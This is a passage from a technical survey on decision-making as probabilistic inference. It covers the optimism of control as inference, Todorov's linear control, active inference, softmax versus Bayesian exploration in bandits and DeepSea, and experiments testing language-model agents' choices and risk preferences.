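Suppose an agent with β = 1 and a uniform default can take a safe action that yields a reward of 1 or a gamble that yields 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.75. Conditioning on success gives the safe action a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble a weight of ¼e³ + ¾e⁰ = 5.77, so the agent gambles with probability 0.68. A softmax on expected reward gives the gamble a weight of only e^0.75 = 2.12, so the agent gambles with probability 0.44.

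Levine explains that the error arises because the agent plans as if it could influence chance events, subject to a penalty for changing their odds. Given that the gamble succeeded, the probability that it won the 3 is 5.02/5.77, or 0.87, instead of 0.25. If the agent could raise the probability to 0.87, the gamble would pay 2.61 on average. The KL divergence between the changed odds and the true ones is 0.86 nats. Subtracting this penalty from 2.61 leaves 1.75, which is log 5.77, the value the agent gives to the gamble.

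If losing the gamble meant a payoff of −100 instead of 0, the gamble's average payoff would be about −74, but the agent would still gamble 65% of the time. Raising β, which normally makes a softmax agent choose better, makes this error worse. In the original gamble, an agent with β = 5 gambles more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 22% for a softmax on expected reward. Conditioning on success favours the safe action only when β is below about 0.26.

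If many people chose at random and succeeded with a probability proportional to the exponential of their payoff, 68% of the successful ones would be gamblers. Bayes' rule gives this figure correctly, but it describes only the people who did well. To plan, an agent has to know how each action turns out on average, including for those who did badly.

### Holding the odds fixed

Levine's solution is to keep chance events at their true probabilities and let only the agent's policy vary. Among the path distributions this allows, he looks for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. This form of variational inference leads back to the soft Bellman recursion, with a plain average over the next states.

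In the gamble, the closest policy gambles with probability 0.44, but it is still 0.56 nats from the posterior. So in an environment with chance, the softmax plan approximates a posterior that no real agent could carry out. Levine admits that this is less satisfying than exact inference. The repair also assumes that the agent knows the odds, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies a further shortcoming when the agent has to learn them.

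Levine treats a discount factor of γ as a probability of 1 − γ that each step ends the task, which makes even an otherwise deterministic environment random. Conditioning on success would distort this probability like any other, so a planner that discounts still needs the repair.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, reach the same solution without imagining any success. They draw the problem as a tree with branching points for the agent's choices and for chance events, and they let β differ between branching points:

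V = (1/β) log Σₓ Q(x) exp(β[R(x) + V(x)])

At a chance event, Q(x) is the true probability of outcome x, R(x) is its reward and V(x) is the value of what follows. The table shows how changing β at the draw affects the gamble if the agent keeps β = 1 for its own choice.

| β at the draw | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.68 |
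| 0 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Very large and negative | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Conditioning on success goes wrong because it uses the same β for chance events as for the agent's own choices. The correct setting for chance events is the limit β → 0, where the log-sum-exp becomes a plain average. A negative β describes an opponent who tries to lower the agent's payoff, and as β goes to −∞ the agent plans for the worst case, as a minimax chess program does. With a different β for each kind of step, the same equation can describe a game like backgammon, which has two players and dice.

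Ortega and Braun also interpret β as the number of samples an agent draws before taking the best one. They prove that the difference between this procedure and softmax shrinks exponentially as β grows. The proof supports this interpretation less than it seems to, because both methods almost always pick the best option when β is large.

### When the agent can change the odds

The optimistic formula is correct for a class of problems studied in Todorov (2009), *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, in which the agent sets the probabilities of the next state directly. Without the agent's intervention, the system moves from state s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s). The agent can replace these probabilities with its own, u(s′ | s), at a cost of KL(u ‖ p). It also incurs a cost c(s) in every state it visits until it reaches a goal.

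In Todorov's simplest example, the agent can bias a fair coin. Heads carries a penalty of 1 and tails carries none. The best policy gives heads a probability of 0.27, because removing heads altogether would require too large a change from a fair coin.

In longer problems, let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, and define the state's desirability as z(s) = exp(−v(s)). Then

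z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

and the best choice of u(s′ | s) is proportional to p(s′ | s) z(s′). The equation for z contains no maximum and is linear, so a computer can solve it with standard methods for linear equations. Policy iteration, a common planning method, alternates between evaluating a policy, which means solving a similar set of equations, and improving it. Todorov's method needs to solve such a set only once. It loses this advantage if the agent discounts future costs, because the equation is then no longer linear.

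Todorov tested the method on a map of 190,914 internet routers, where it found the lengths of the shortest paths to a given router about five times faster than dynamic programming. He also converted an ordinary planning problem into this form. An agent had to decide how much to spend on repairing a machine that tended to deteriorate. The approximate policy performed 0.9% worse than the best one, while random choices performed 64% worse. Todorov had no bound on how large such errors could be in other problems.

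*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) shows that, for this class of problems, planning is identical to Bayesian inference. The best distribution over paths is the system's natural distribution multiplied by exp(−total cost) and rescaled. Kappen and colleagues tested this on a block-stacking task in which each move shifts one block to a neighbouring position. When moving the first block left or right was equally good, the solution gave each direction the same probability. Exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for just four blocks and six positions. They also tried two approximate methods. Belief propagation often failed on larger problems, while the slower cluster variation method found a correct plan in every case they ran with a set goal. Treating planning as inference therefore makes more algorithms available, but the inference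 itself is still hard to compute.

These models require that anything the agent can bring about could also happen by chance, and that unlikely outcomes take more effort. This makes sense for a noisy system that the agent can push. In Todorov's continuous version, the penalty for a push of size u is proportional to u²/σ², where σ measures the noise, so doubling σ cuts the penalty for the same push to a quarter. This link between noise and effort can be a serious limitation, because noisier joints don't reduce the energy a real robot's motors use.

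As a model of cognition, the approach needs no separate search over actions. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* tested it on a seven-level decision tree with two branches at each decision point and randomly assigned costs. With a uniform default policy, the agent's average cost was close to an exact planner's.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as parts of a single process of inference. An active inference agent's goals are prior beliefs about the states it will end up in, so it has no separate reward function. It infers which policy it is going to follow and samples its actions from that belief.

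Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, give each policy a prior probability proportional to exp(β × value), where

value = −KL(predicted final states ‖ desired final states)

This equals the entropy of the predicted final states plus the expected log of their desired probabilities. The second term plays the role of expected utility, and the first rewards the agent for keeping many final states possible.

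Such an agent tries to match its desired distribution. Suppose it believes that it will end up in a park with probability 0.8 and in a museum with probability 0.2. Going to the park for certain has a value of log 0.8 = −0.22. Choosing by a lottery with the same probabilities has a value of 0, so the agent prefers the lottery. An agent that maximised expected utility, with these log probabilities as its utilities, would go to the park.

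The same feature affects the gamble. If the desired probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the payoffs, the gamble's value is its average payoff of 0.75 plus an entropy of 0.56, leaving out a constant that both actions share. The total of 1.31 is higher than the safe action's 1. The agent has the right odds for the draw, but because it values a varied outcome in itself, it gambles with probability 0.58 at β = 1.

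Other theories leave β to the modeller, whereas Friston and colleagues have the agent infer it. The agent starts with a prior over β, a gamma distribution with a shape of 8 and a rate of 1, and updates its estimate to

β = 8 / (1 − expected value)

The value of a policy can't exceed zero, so β can't exceed 8. β is 4 when the expected value is −1 and 2 when it is −3. The expected value depends on how the agent chooses, so the agent updates β and the expected value in turn until they converge. In the gamble, β converges to about 2.7, and the agent gambles 70% of the time.

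β then measures the agent's confidence that it can reach its goals. Friston and colleagues simulated a game of 16 rounds in which a low offer could disappear or turn into a high one. β declined slowly while the agent waited and rose sharply when the high offer arrived. In another run, the low offer disappeared and β dropped. They note that this resembles the activity of dopamine cells in the brain, although a resemblance in a simulation is only weak evidence that the cells signal β.

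The inferred β, which Friston and colleagues describe as the unique optimal one, is optimal only for the chosen prior. Doubling the prior's shape parameter from 8 to 16 would double β for the same expected value, so the modeller still has to choose a number or fit it to behaviour. But unlike a fixed β, an inferred β implies that the same agent should choose more randomly when its goals are harder to reach. The theory also separates β from the strength of preferences, at least in principle, because β multiplies the entropy as well as the expected utility.

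More troublingly, goals influence what the agent believes about the present. Its belief in each possible current state is multiplied by exp(β × expected value in that state). If the evidence leaves two states equally likely and their expected values differ by 0.5, an agent with β = 4 is 88% sure that it is in the better one. Friston and colleagues present this as an explanation of human optimism. As a standard for how an agent ought to learn, it conflicts with Bayes' rule applied to evidence alone, under which an agent's preferences don't affect its beliefs about which state it is in.

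### Two kinds of free energy

Active inference and the theory of costly deliberation both use the term "free energy", but they mean different things by it. The free energy of a decision is expected utility minus a price for information, and the agent maximises it. Active inference uses variational free energy, which the agent minimises. For a trial distribution q over hypotheses h and evidence d,

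F(q) = Σₕ q(h) log [q(h) / (P(d | h) P(h))] = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log P(d)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the minimum is at the exact posterior. If the slot machine that is equally likely to have a payout rate of 80% or 20% pays out once, an agent that keeps its beliefs at 50–50 has a variational free energy of 0.92. Updating to 80–20 lowers it to 0.69, the minimum.

Gottwald and Braun emphasise that variational free energy is an error measure for how far the agent's trial distribution is from the answer. Many other error measures have the same minimum. The free energy of a decision, by contrast, expresses a real trade-off. Defining utilities as log probabilities converts either formula into the other, but does not explain why an agent should have those utilities or that β.

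Active inference needs a further quantity to evaluate plans, because the agent has not yet made the relevant observations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, give a current version of this expected free energy:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence between predicted and desired states. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state, and novelty is how much it expects to learn about its environment. A policy's probability is proportional to exp(−G − F), where F measures how badly the policy fits the observations so far. If the agent sees every state and already knows the odds, ambiguity and novelty are zero and only risk remains, as in the 2013 model. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes minimising G as optimal under both Bayesian decision theory and experimental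 design, where one chooses observations for what they will reveal.

### Criticisms and new derivations

Gottwald and Braun object that variational inference doesn't determine how to combine an agent's goals with its model of the world. Active inference researchers have done this in different ways, and the resulting agents behave very differently even in simple grid worlds. One version multiplies the model's predictions by the desired probabilities, which Gottwald and Braun show is the same as control as inference. Without Levine's repair, an agent using this version would take the gamble with probability 0.68.

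Their second objection concerns versions that use expected free energy, G. In ordinary variational inference, the agent adjusts q to fit a fixed target. Here the target contains G, which depends on q, so the target changes as the agent adjusts q. In practice, researchers minimise one free energy for perception and another for action, although the theory appealed because a single quantity would explain both. Many of these models also treat successive states as independent, which can stop an agent from reaching its goal in an environment where each state depends on the one before.

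*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) responds to the second objection by deriving planning from a single variational free energy. It adds two kinds of priors to the agent's model. Preference priors describe desired future states, and epistemic priors make the agent seek information. The free energy then splits into

F(q) = expected G + complexity

where complexity is the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs and plans from its original model. This has the same form as the free energy of a decision, with the sign reversed, β = 1 and −G as the utility. The derivation doesn't answer the first objection, however, because it works only with suitably chosen epistemic priors, and an agent could have others.

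Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) report that epistemic priors made simulated agents seek information. They also compared agents that infer a fixed sequence of actions with agents that infer a policy, which can respond to what happens along the way. The agents that inferred a policy did better when the results of actions were uncertain.

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) abandons expected free energy. Kenny's agent perceives and acts by minimising a single KL divergence between its predictions and its model of the world. For perception, this divergence is the usual variational free energy. For action, it differs by an entropy term from a form of expected free energy that other researchers had not used. Kenny keeps the idea of acting by inference and shows that it doesn't depend on Friston's more general claims about living things.

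All these versions still need a desired distribution, and Torresan and colleagues observe that researchers have paid little attention to how to specify it. They compared four agents in a small grid world. The agents' goals were either strict or flexible, and some agents also had intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment.

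## Exploration when values are uncertain

An agent can plan without testing anything if it knows the rewards and the odds, but if it has to learn them, it must also decide which options to test. Softmax doesn't account for how much evidence supports each estimate, so a softmax agent can choose very differently from a Bayesian agent with the same data.

### The same averages with more evidence

Suppose option A has succeeded 7 times in 10 trials and option B 5 times in 10. A softmax agent with β = 5 that uses average rewards as values picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If A later has 70 successes in 100 trials and B has 50 in 100, the averages haven't changed, so the agent still picks A 73% of the time.

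A Bayesian learner with uniform priors starts with the posteriors Beta(8, 4) for A and Beta(6, 6) for B. The probability that A has the higher success rate is

P(θ_A > θ_B) = ∫₀¹ p_A(x) P(θ_B < x) dx = 0.8065

With 100 trials of each option, the posteriors are Beta(71, 31) and Beta(51, 51), and the probability that A has the higher success rate rises to 0.9980. Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each option from its posterior and takes the option with the higher draw, so it picks A with these probabilities, and B's share of choices falls from 19% to 0.2%.

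In this example, a softmax agent could match Thompson sampling by raising β from about 7 to about 31, but this doesn't work if the agent knows some options better than others. Suppose A has 70 successes in 100 trials, B has 1 in 2, and a third option, C, has 50 in 100. B and C have the same average, so softmax picks them equally often at every β. But only B is worth testing, because it still has a 22% chance of being better than A, while C is almost certainly worse.

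### Looking ahead

A Bayes-optimal agent plans its exploration by working out what it might learn from each action and how it would use that knowledge. Suppose it has two rounds left. A familiar option pays 1 with probability 0.55, and the agent has a uniform prior over the success rate of a new one. Taking the familiar option twice earns 1.10 on average. If the agent tries the new option first, it expects 0.5 from that round. After a success, the new option's expected success rate is 2/3, so the agent stays with it. After a failure it is 1/3, so the agent goes back to the familiar option. The expected total is

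0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108

The agent should therefore try the new option first, even though it is worse on average. With only one round left, the agent should take the familiar one.

Planning further ahead quickly becomes unmanageable. With two options that can each succeed or fail, every round has four possible results, so 20 rounds have about 10¹² possible histories. In a simple bandit problem, the agent can merge histories that have the same numbers of successes and failures for each option, which leaves about 10,000 cases. The mathematician John Gittins also showed how to solve many bandit problems by calculating an index for each option separately.

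These shortcuts rarely work if actions have lasting consequences or if one option provides information about others. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, Brendan O'Donoghue, Ian Osband and Catalin Ionescu add that direct approximations can fail exponentially badly if they need more computing power than the agent has. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore look for methods that need less computation but still explore well.

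Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is one of the oldest exploration methods. The agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, so it never has to compute how its beliefs might change in the future. It explores because the drawn hypothesis sometimes assigns a high value to an uncertain option, and it stops exploring as the posterior narrows.

### One unknown action

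O'Donoghue and colleagues compare exploration methods on a bandit problem with N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal prior probability, so trying it once reveals which. Each of the other actions gives 0.999. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action from the start.

If there are more than three rounds, the Bayes-optimal agent tries action 2 immediately. If the action yields 2, the agent has lost nothing. If it yields −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with action 1 and never tries action 2 again. The expected regret is therefore 1.5.

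Thompson sampling tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it learns whether the action is good. If the action is good, the agent waits one round on average and loses 1. If the action is bad, the agent loses 3 when it tries it. The expected regret is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. K-learning, a softmax method that includes a bonus for uncertainty, has an expected regret of at most 2.2. Neither method's expected regret grows with N.

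Soft Q-learning applies the soft Bellman recursion to the agent's current estimates. Even if the agent knows that action 2 pays 0 on average, it tries the action with a probability of only about

1 / [1 + (N − 1)e^β]

With 100 actions, the agent waits about 270 rounds on average at β = 1 and about 14,700 at β = 5. Until it finds out which action is best, the best setting is β = 0, at which it chooses at random and waits 100 rounds on average. Even if it always takes the best action after that, its expected regret is about 51, which grows in proportion to the number of actions.

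Raising β only makes the agent favor the actions it already understands more strongly. The agent errs by reducing the posterior to its mean before choosing. Its estimate of 0 for action 2 is correct, so the error does not come from Bayes' rule.

### When exploration takes many steps

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a similar problem in which the agent needs a whole sequence of actions to learn an unknown reward. Each episode, or run through the task, starts at the left end of a chain of L states. In every state but the last, the agent can leave the chain with zero reward or move right and incur a tiny penalty. The reward in the last state is either always 1 or always −1, with equal prior probability.

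The expected payoff at the end is zero, so soft Q-learning assigns almost equal values to moving right and leaving. It moves right with probability one half in each state. In a chain of 20 states, reaching the end requires 19 consecutive moves right, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average. A Bayes-optimal agent reaches the end in the first episode, and Thompson sampling takes two episodes on average.

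An agent can fail in the same way even if it knows the exact posterior. In every state of the chain, the probability that moving right is optimal is one half. An agent that draws its action from this probability separately in each state therefore does no better than soft Q-learning. It may move right a few times and then leave, which is never optimal, because the agent should go all the way if the reward at the end is 1 and leave at once if the reward is −1.

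The Bayesian control rule acts inconsistently when it draws a new hypothesis at every step, which is why it performed poorly in Ortega and Braun's example of a reward that requires a long run of identical actions. Thompson sampling avoids this problem by keeping the same hypothesis for a whole episode.

DeepSea, a common test of exploration, extends the idea to a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at each step, either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent reaches it only by going right every time. An agent that chooses at random takes about 2ᴺ episodes to find the reward, which *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts at about a million for N = 20 and 10¹⁵ for N = 50.

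O'Donoghue and colleagues tested three agents on DeepSea. When the agents stored a separate estimate for each state, Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on larger grids, while soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar when the agents used small neural networks. For Thompson sampling, the researchers trained 20 networks and used the differences between them to approximate a posterior.

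Soft Q-learning also did worse on some basic tasks, including an ordinary bandit problem. The researchers suspect that the β that worked best on DeepSea made its choices too random when many actions were available.

DeepSea is an extreme case because the penalties lead the agent away from the only reward. The experiments show how badly softmax can explore, but not how often real tasks have this structure.

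### Why a schedule for β is not enough

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) examines mathematically whether softmax works on bandit problems if β rises as the agent gathers evidence, using average rewards as values. With two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, the lowest regret a generally reliable method can achieve over T rounds grows in proportion to (log T)/Δ.

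If β rises too slowly, the agent keeps choosing the worse arm. Even if it knows both means exactly, it chooses the worse arm with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). At β = 5 and Δ = 0.2, this is 27% of the time, so the agent loses about 54 units of reward in every 1,000 rounds. To keep regret near the minimum, β must rise at least as fast as log(tΔ²)/Δ, where t is the round number.

If β rises too fast, the agent may stop trying the better arm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that for any schedule with β greater than 2 log t in every round, there is a two-armed problem in which expected regret grows in proportion to T. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise. If the better arm gives 0 at first, its average is 0, and the agent tries it again in round t with probability at most exp(−β/2). These probabilities can fall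 so quickly that their sum over all future rounds is finite, which leaves a real chance that the agent never tries the arm again.

For example, let β = 3 log t and suppose the better arm pays off 60% of the time. The agent tries each arm once and then follows softmax. The better arm fails on its first trial with probability 0.4. If it does, the agent has about a 29% chance of never choosing it again. The agent therefore has at least a 12% chance of settling on the worse arm forever, and it can't correct the mistake because it collects no more data on the better arm.

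The two requirements conflict. If Δ is below 0.5, (log t)/Δ is greater than 2 log t, so a β that eventually rises fast enough to avoid the worse arm is too high for an agent whose estimates are still poor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule that works, which keeps β at 1 for a long initial period and then raises it sharply. Setting the length of that period requires knowing both Δ and the total number of rounds, but an agent usually doesn't know both.

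A simpler fix is to have the agent keep testing every arm. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that alternates long periods of softmax choice with short periods in which it tries every arm equally often. With ten arms and one choice of settings, the tenth cycle has 100 rounds of equal testing followed by 10,240 rounds of softmax.

They prove that, with the right settings, the regret of this method grows as log T raised to a power only slightly above one. For a Δ of 0.1 and the settings in this example, their bound includes a constant of more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee is less useful than it sounds. Small amounts of testing nonetheless worked well in their experiments, which used bandit methods to speed up the training of image and speech classifiers.

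### Putting uncertainty inside the softmax

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues start from the version of softmax that adds Gumbel (double exponential) noise to each option's value. Their method, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, multiplies each option's noise by C/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option and C is a constant. A rarely tried option has more noise, so the agent is more likely to choose it despite a low average.

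If every option has been tried n times, this method is an ordinary softmax with β = √n/C. It can be run without knowing Δ or T. For two arms, its regret grows in proportion to (log T)²/Δ, a factor of log T worse than the best methods.

K-learning instead adds a bonus to each option's value. Suppose the agent's belief about the value θ of an option has mean m and variance v. K-learning replaces the mean with

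(1/β) log E[exp(βθ)]

where E is the average over the posterior. For a normally distributed belief, this equals m + βv/2, so the bonus is proportional to the variance. For the unknown action that pays 2 or −2, the score at β = 10.2 is about 1.93, well above the 1 that the agent can get for certain. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' calculation, the agent tries the action 94% of the time.

This is the same log-sum-exp that made control as inference too optimistic about gambles. Overvaluing a lottery leads to repeated losses because the odds stay the same however often the agent plays. Here the bonus comes from epistemic uncertainty, so it disappears as the agent tries the option. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) describes K-learning as making the agent seek risk that comes from its own lack of knowledge.

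For tasks with many steps, K-learning adds the bonus to the soft Bellman recursion:

K(s, a) = estimated reward + σ²β / [2n(s, a)] + Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V is the log-sum-exp of K over the available actions, n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, p̂ is its estimate of the transition probabilities, and σ is a constant. The bonus propagates backwards through the values, so the agent has a reason to head for an unfamiliar state many steps away. The agent also changes β over time. For example, after it has tried the unknown action once, β becomes infinite and the agent always takes the best action.

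O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that K-learning's policy stays close to the true probability that each action is optimal, by bounding the KL divergence from those probabilities to the policy. This divergence is infinite if the policy rules out an action that might be optimal, so the bound guarantees that the agent eventually tries any such action.

Tarbouriech and colleagues aim directly at a related quantity, the probability that the optimal policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. On average, Thompson sampling visits states and takes actions with exactly these probabilities. Calculating them is usually intractable, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. Let λ(s, a) be the probability that the agent reaches state s and takes action a there. VAPOR chooses λ to maximise

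Σ λ(s, a) [m(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

where m is the expected reward and σ measures the agent's uncertainty about it. The second term encourages the agent to visit places it rarely goes, but only if it is uncertain about the reward there. This amounts to a separate β for each state and action. K-learning is closely related to the special case in which they all share one β.

The table applies these methods to options A and B. The K-learning and VAPOR results assume that beliefs are normally distributed, with mean equal to the average reward and variance 1/(4n). Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration uses C = ½.

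| Method | Probability of A after 10 trials each | After 100 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| K-learning | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| VAPOR | 0.70 | 0.93 |

All the repaired methods respond to the extra evidence, though K-learning and VAPOR keep testing B longer than Thompson sampling does. In tasks with many steps, the best known regret guarantees for these three methods grow with the square root of the number of steps and differ only by constants and logarithmic factors. *EUBRL* (2025) proves a bound with the same square-root growth, plus terms that depend on the prior, for another Bayesian agent that uses epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration.

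VAPOR solved large DeepSea grids faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning. Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simplified version on 57 Atari games, where it needed about half as much play as a standard agent to reach that agent's peak score. It needed about two thirds as much play as an agent with a fixed entropy bonus, as in ordinary softmax. The advantage is much smaller than in DeepSea, which suggests that exploration matters in these games but is not the only difficulty.

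### Estimating uncertainty with neural networks

The repairs need a good estimate of the agent's uncertainty, which is hard to get from a large neural network. A common approach is to train several networks on the same data and use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that such networks can agree even where they have no data, so the agent has no incentive to explore there.

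They found two more problems when agents used these estimates to plan. Many methods add a fixed random function to each network to keep the networks different, but during training this function added noise to the estimated rewards. The networks also gradually lost their ability to learn as the agent's exploration targets changed. In a U-shaped maze, a growing share of their neurons became inactive and the agent stopped reaching new places.

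Diaz-Bone and colleagues used random functions that preserve uncertainty far from the data, trained the reward and uncertainty estimates separately, and partly reset some of the networks at regular intervals. Their agent reached more new states and earned more reward than strong alternatives on a range of control tasks.

An agent's uncertainty must also come from more than its past data. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* considers agents that represent uncertainty by resampling what they have observed. Early in DeepSea, an agent may have seen only rewards of zero, so every resample contains only zeros. Without a prior that allows for unseen rewards, the agent has no reason to look for them.

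### Softmax over learned scores

A softmax agent can also find the best arm without estimating uncertainty if it uses learned scores instead of average rewards. In the gradient bandit algorithm, the agent keeps a score for each arm and chooses by softmax with β = 1. After choosing arm a and receiving reward R, it adds η(1 − P(a))R to that arm's score and subtracts ηP(b)R from the score of every other arm b, where η is the learning rate.

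*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a small enough constant learning rate, this agent eventually settles on the best arm, provided no two arms have the same mean reward. As the agent commits more to one arm, each update changes the scores less, so the probability of choosing any other arm falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so the agent tries every arm infinitely often. In the failure that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe, the corresponding sum is finite.

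*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate. But an agent may lose much reward before it finds the best arm. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) show in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* that with two arms, regret grows only logarithmically if the learning rate is below a threshold proportional to Δ. Above the threshold, regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds. With K arms, the learning rate must also fall in proportion to 1/K. The designer therefore still must know something about Δ, as with the schedules for β.

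Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves logarithmic regret for any number of arms if

η ≤ Δ²ₘᵢₙ / [120 Δₘₐₓ log(nk)]

where k is the number of arms, n is the number of rounds, and Δₘᵢₙ and Δₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm and a worse one. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and gaps of 0.1 and 1, η has to be below about 0.000007. At that rate, the guarantee allows more regret than the agent would have if it always chose the worst arm.

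Lattimore calls the requirement disappointing, but the dependence on the square of the smallest gap is probably unavoidable. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), which studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm, he gives an example with two good arms and many bad ones. In this example, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds if η is a large enough multiple of Δ²ₘᵢₙ.

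### When plain softmax explores enough

O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that softmax methods without a measure of uncertainty are popular for good reasons. These methods are easy to combine with neural networks and can perform extremely well when efficient exploration is not the main difficulty. This is the case when rewards are frequent enough for an agent to find them through random variation, or when many options are nearly as good as the best.

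Overman and Bayati (2026) give a precise version of the second case in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*. They assume many arms whose success rates come from a prior that makes near-perfect arms reasonably common. For example, with a uniform prior and 100 arms, about ten will succeed more than 90% of the time. The agent tries each arm once and then chooses by softmax over the arms' average rewards, with β rising in proportion to log t.

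Overman and Bayati prove that if the number of arms is about √T, the average regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible rate. The agent may still abandon a good arm after bad luck, as in the two-armed problem, but it loses little because other good arms remain. They suggest that something similar could explain why language models can be trained on problems with checkable answers without measuring uncertainty. If the base model already gives correct answers reasonably often, training can make those answers more common without searching for new ones. They present this as an analogy, since the theorem covers only a simple bandit.

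With many options and little time, Thompson sampling can explore too much. If an agent has 1,000 untried arms with uniform priors, the highest of its 1,000 draws will almost always be above 0.99. Even if it has found an arm that succeeds 95% of the time, it will usually try a new one. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) proposes a rule that explores only when the likely benefit is large enough.

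Osband's agent usually follows a policy that nearly always takes the option with the highest expected reward. Occasionally it considers trying something else. It then multiplies each option's expected improvement over the current best by a measure of how rarely it would otherwise choose that option, and ignores any option whose product is below a fixed threshold. With the settings in the experiments and uniform priors, a simplified version of the agent stops trying new options once it finds one with an expected success rate above 0.86. The rule therefore works much like Simon's aspiration level.

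Over 1,000 rounds, this agent did about as well as Thompson sampling with 10 arms and much better with 1,000. With the same settings, it also matched or outperformed Thompson sampling on DeepSea. Osband has not proved a full regret bound for it. In a longer task, an agent that stops at 0.86 will sometimes miss a better arm that it would have had time to find.

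## Tests on language-model agents

Language models are trained to predict text and then trained further. Nobody programs them to update beliefs by Bayes' rule or choose among options by softmax, so only experiments can show whether either formula describes their behavior. A good fit to one set of choices is weak evidence for either formula, because a Bayesian learner and a softmax agent often make the same choices. A better test changes the problem in a way that would alter only one agent's choices.

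### Experiments that separate the models

The table compares a softmax agent that uses average rewards as its values with a Bayesian learner that chooses by Thompson sampling.

| Change to the problem | Softmax with a fixed β | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence, same averages | No change | Picks the better option more often |
| All payoffs ten times larger | Picks the better option more often | No change |
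| Same evidence in another order | No change | No change |
| A copy of one option | The copies take a larger share | No change, if the learner knows it is a copy |

Reordering the evidence can't distinguish these two agents, but it does reveal learners that follow neither rule, such as one that uses the delta rule and gives recent results more weight.

Higher stakes should strongly affect a softmax agent's choices. At β = 1, if one option is worth 0 and the value of the other rises from 1 to 10, the agent goes from choosing the better option 73% of the time to choosing it 99.995% of the time. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a simple game for imaginary money. Three were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The others were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Multiplying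 every prize by ten changed no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points.

This means little for models that already made the same choice almost every time. But in two versions of the game, Qwen3.8 chose one action 67% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning and the base prize was $100. If β were fixed per dollar, that share should rise to 99.9% at $1,000. The model seems to respond to the relative sizes of the prizes, so a β fitted at one scale would not predict its choices at another.

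An agent's risk preferences can also change with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, and roughly 15% at $10 million. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. A researcher who assumed utility was proportional to money could mistake the increase in risk aversion for a change in β.

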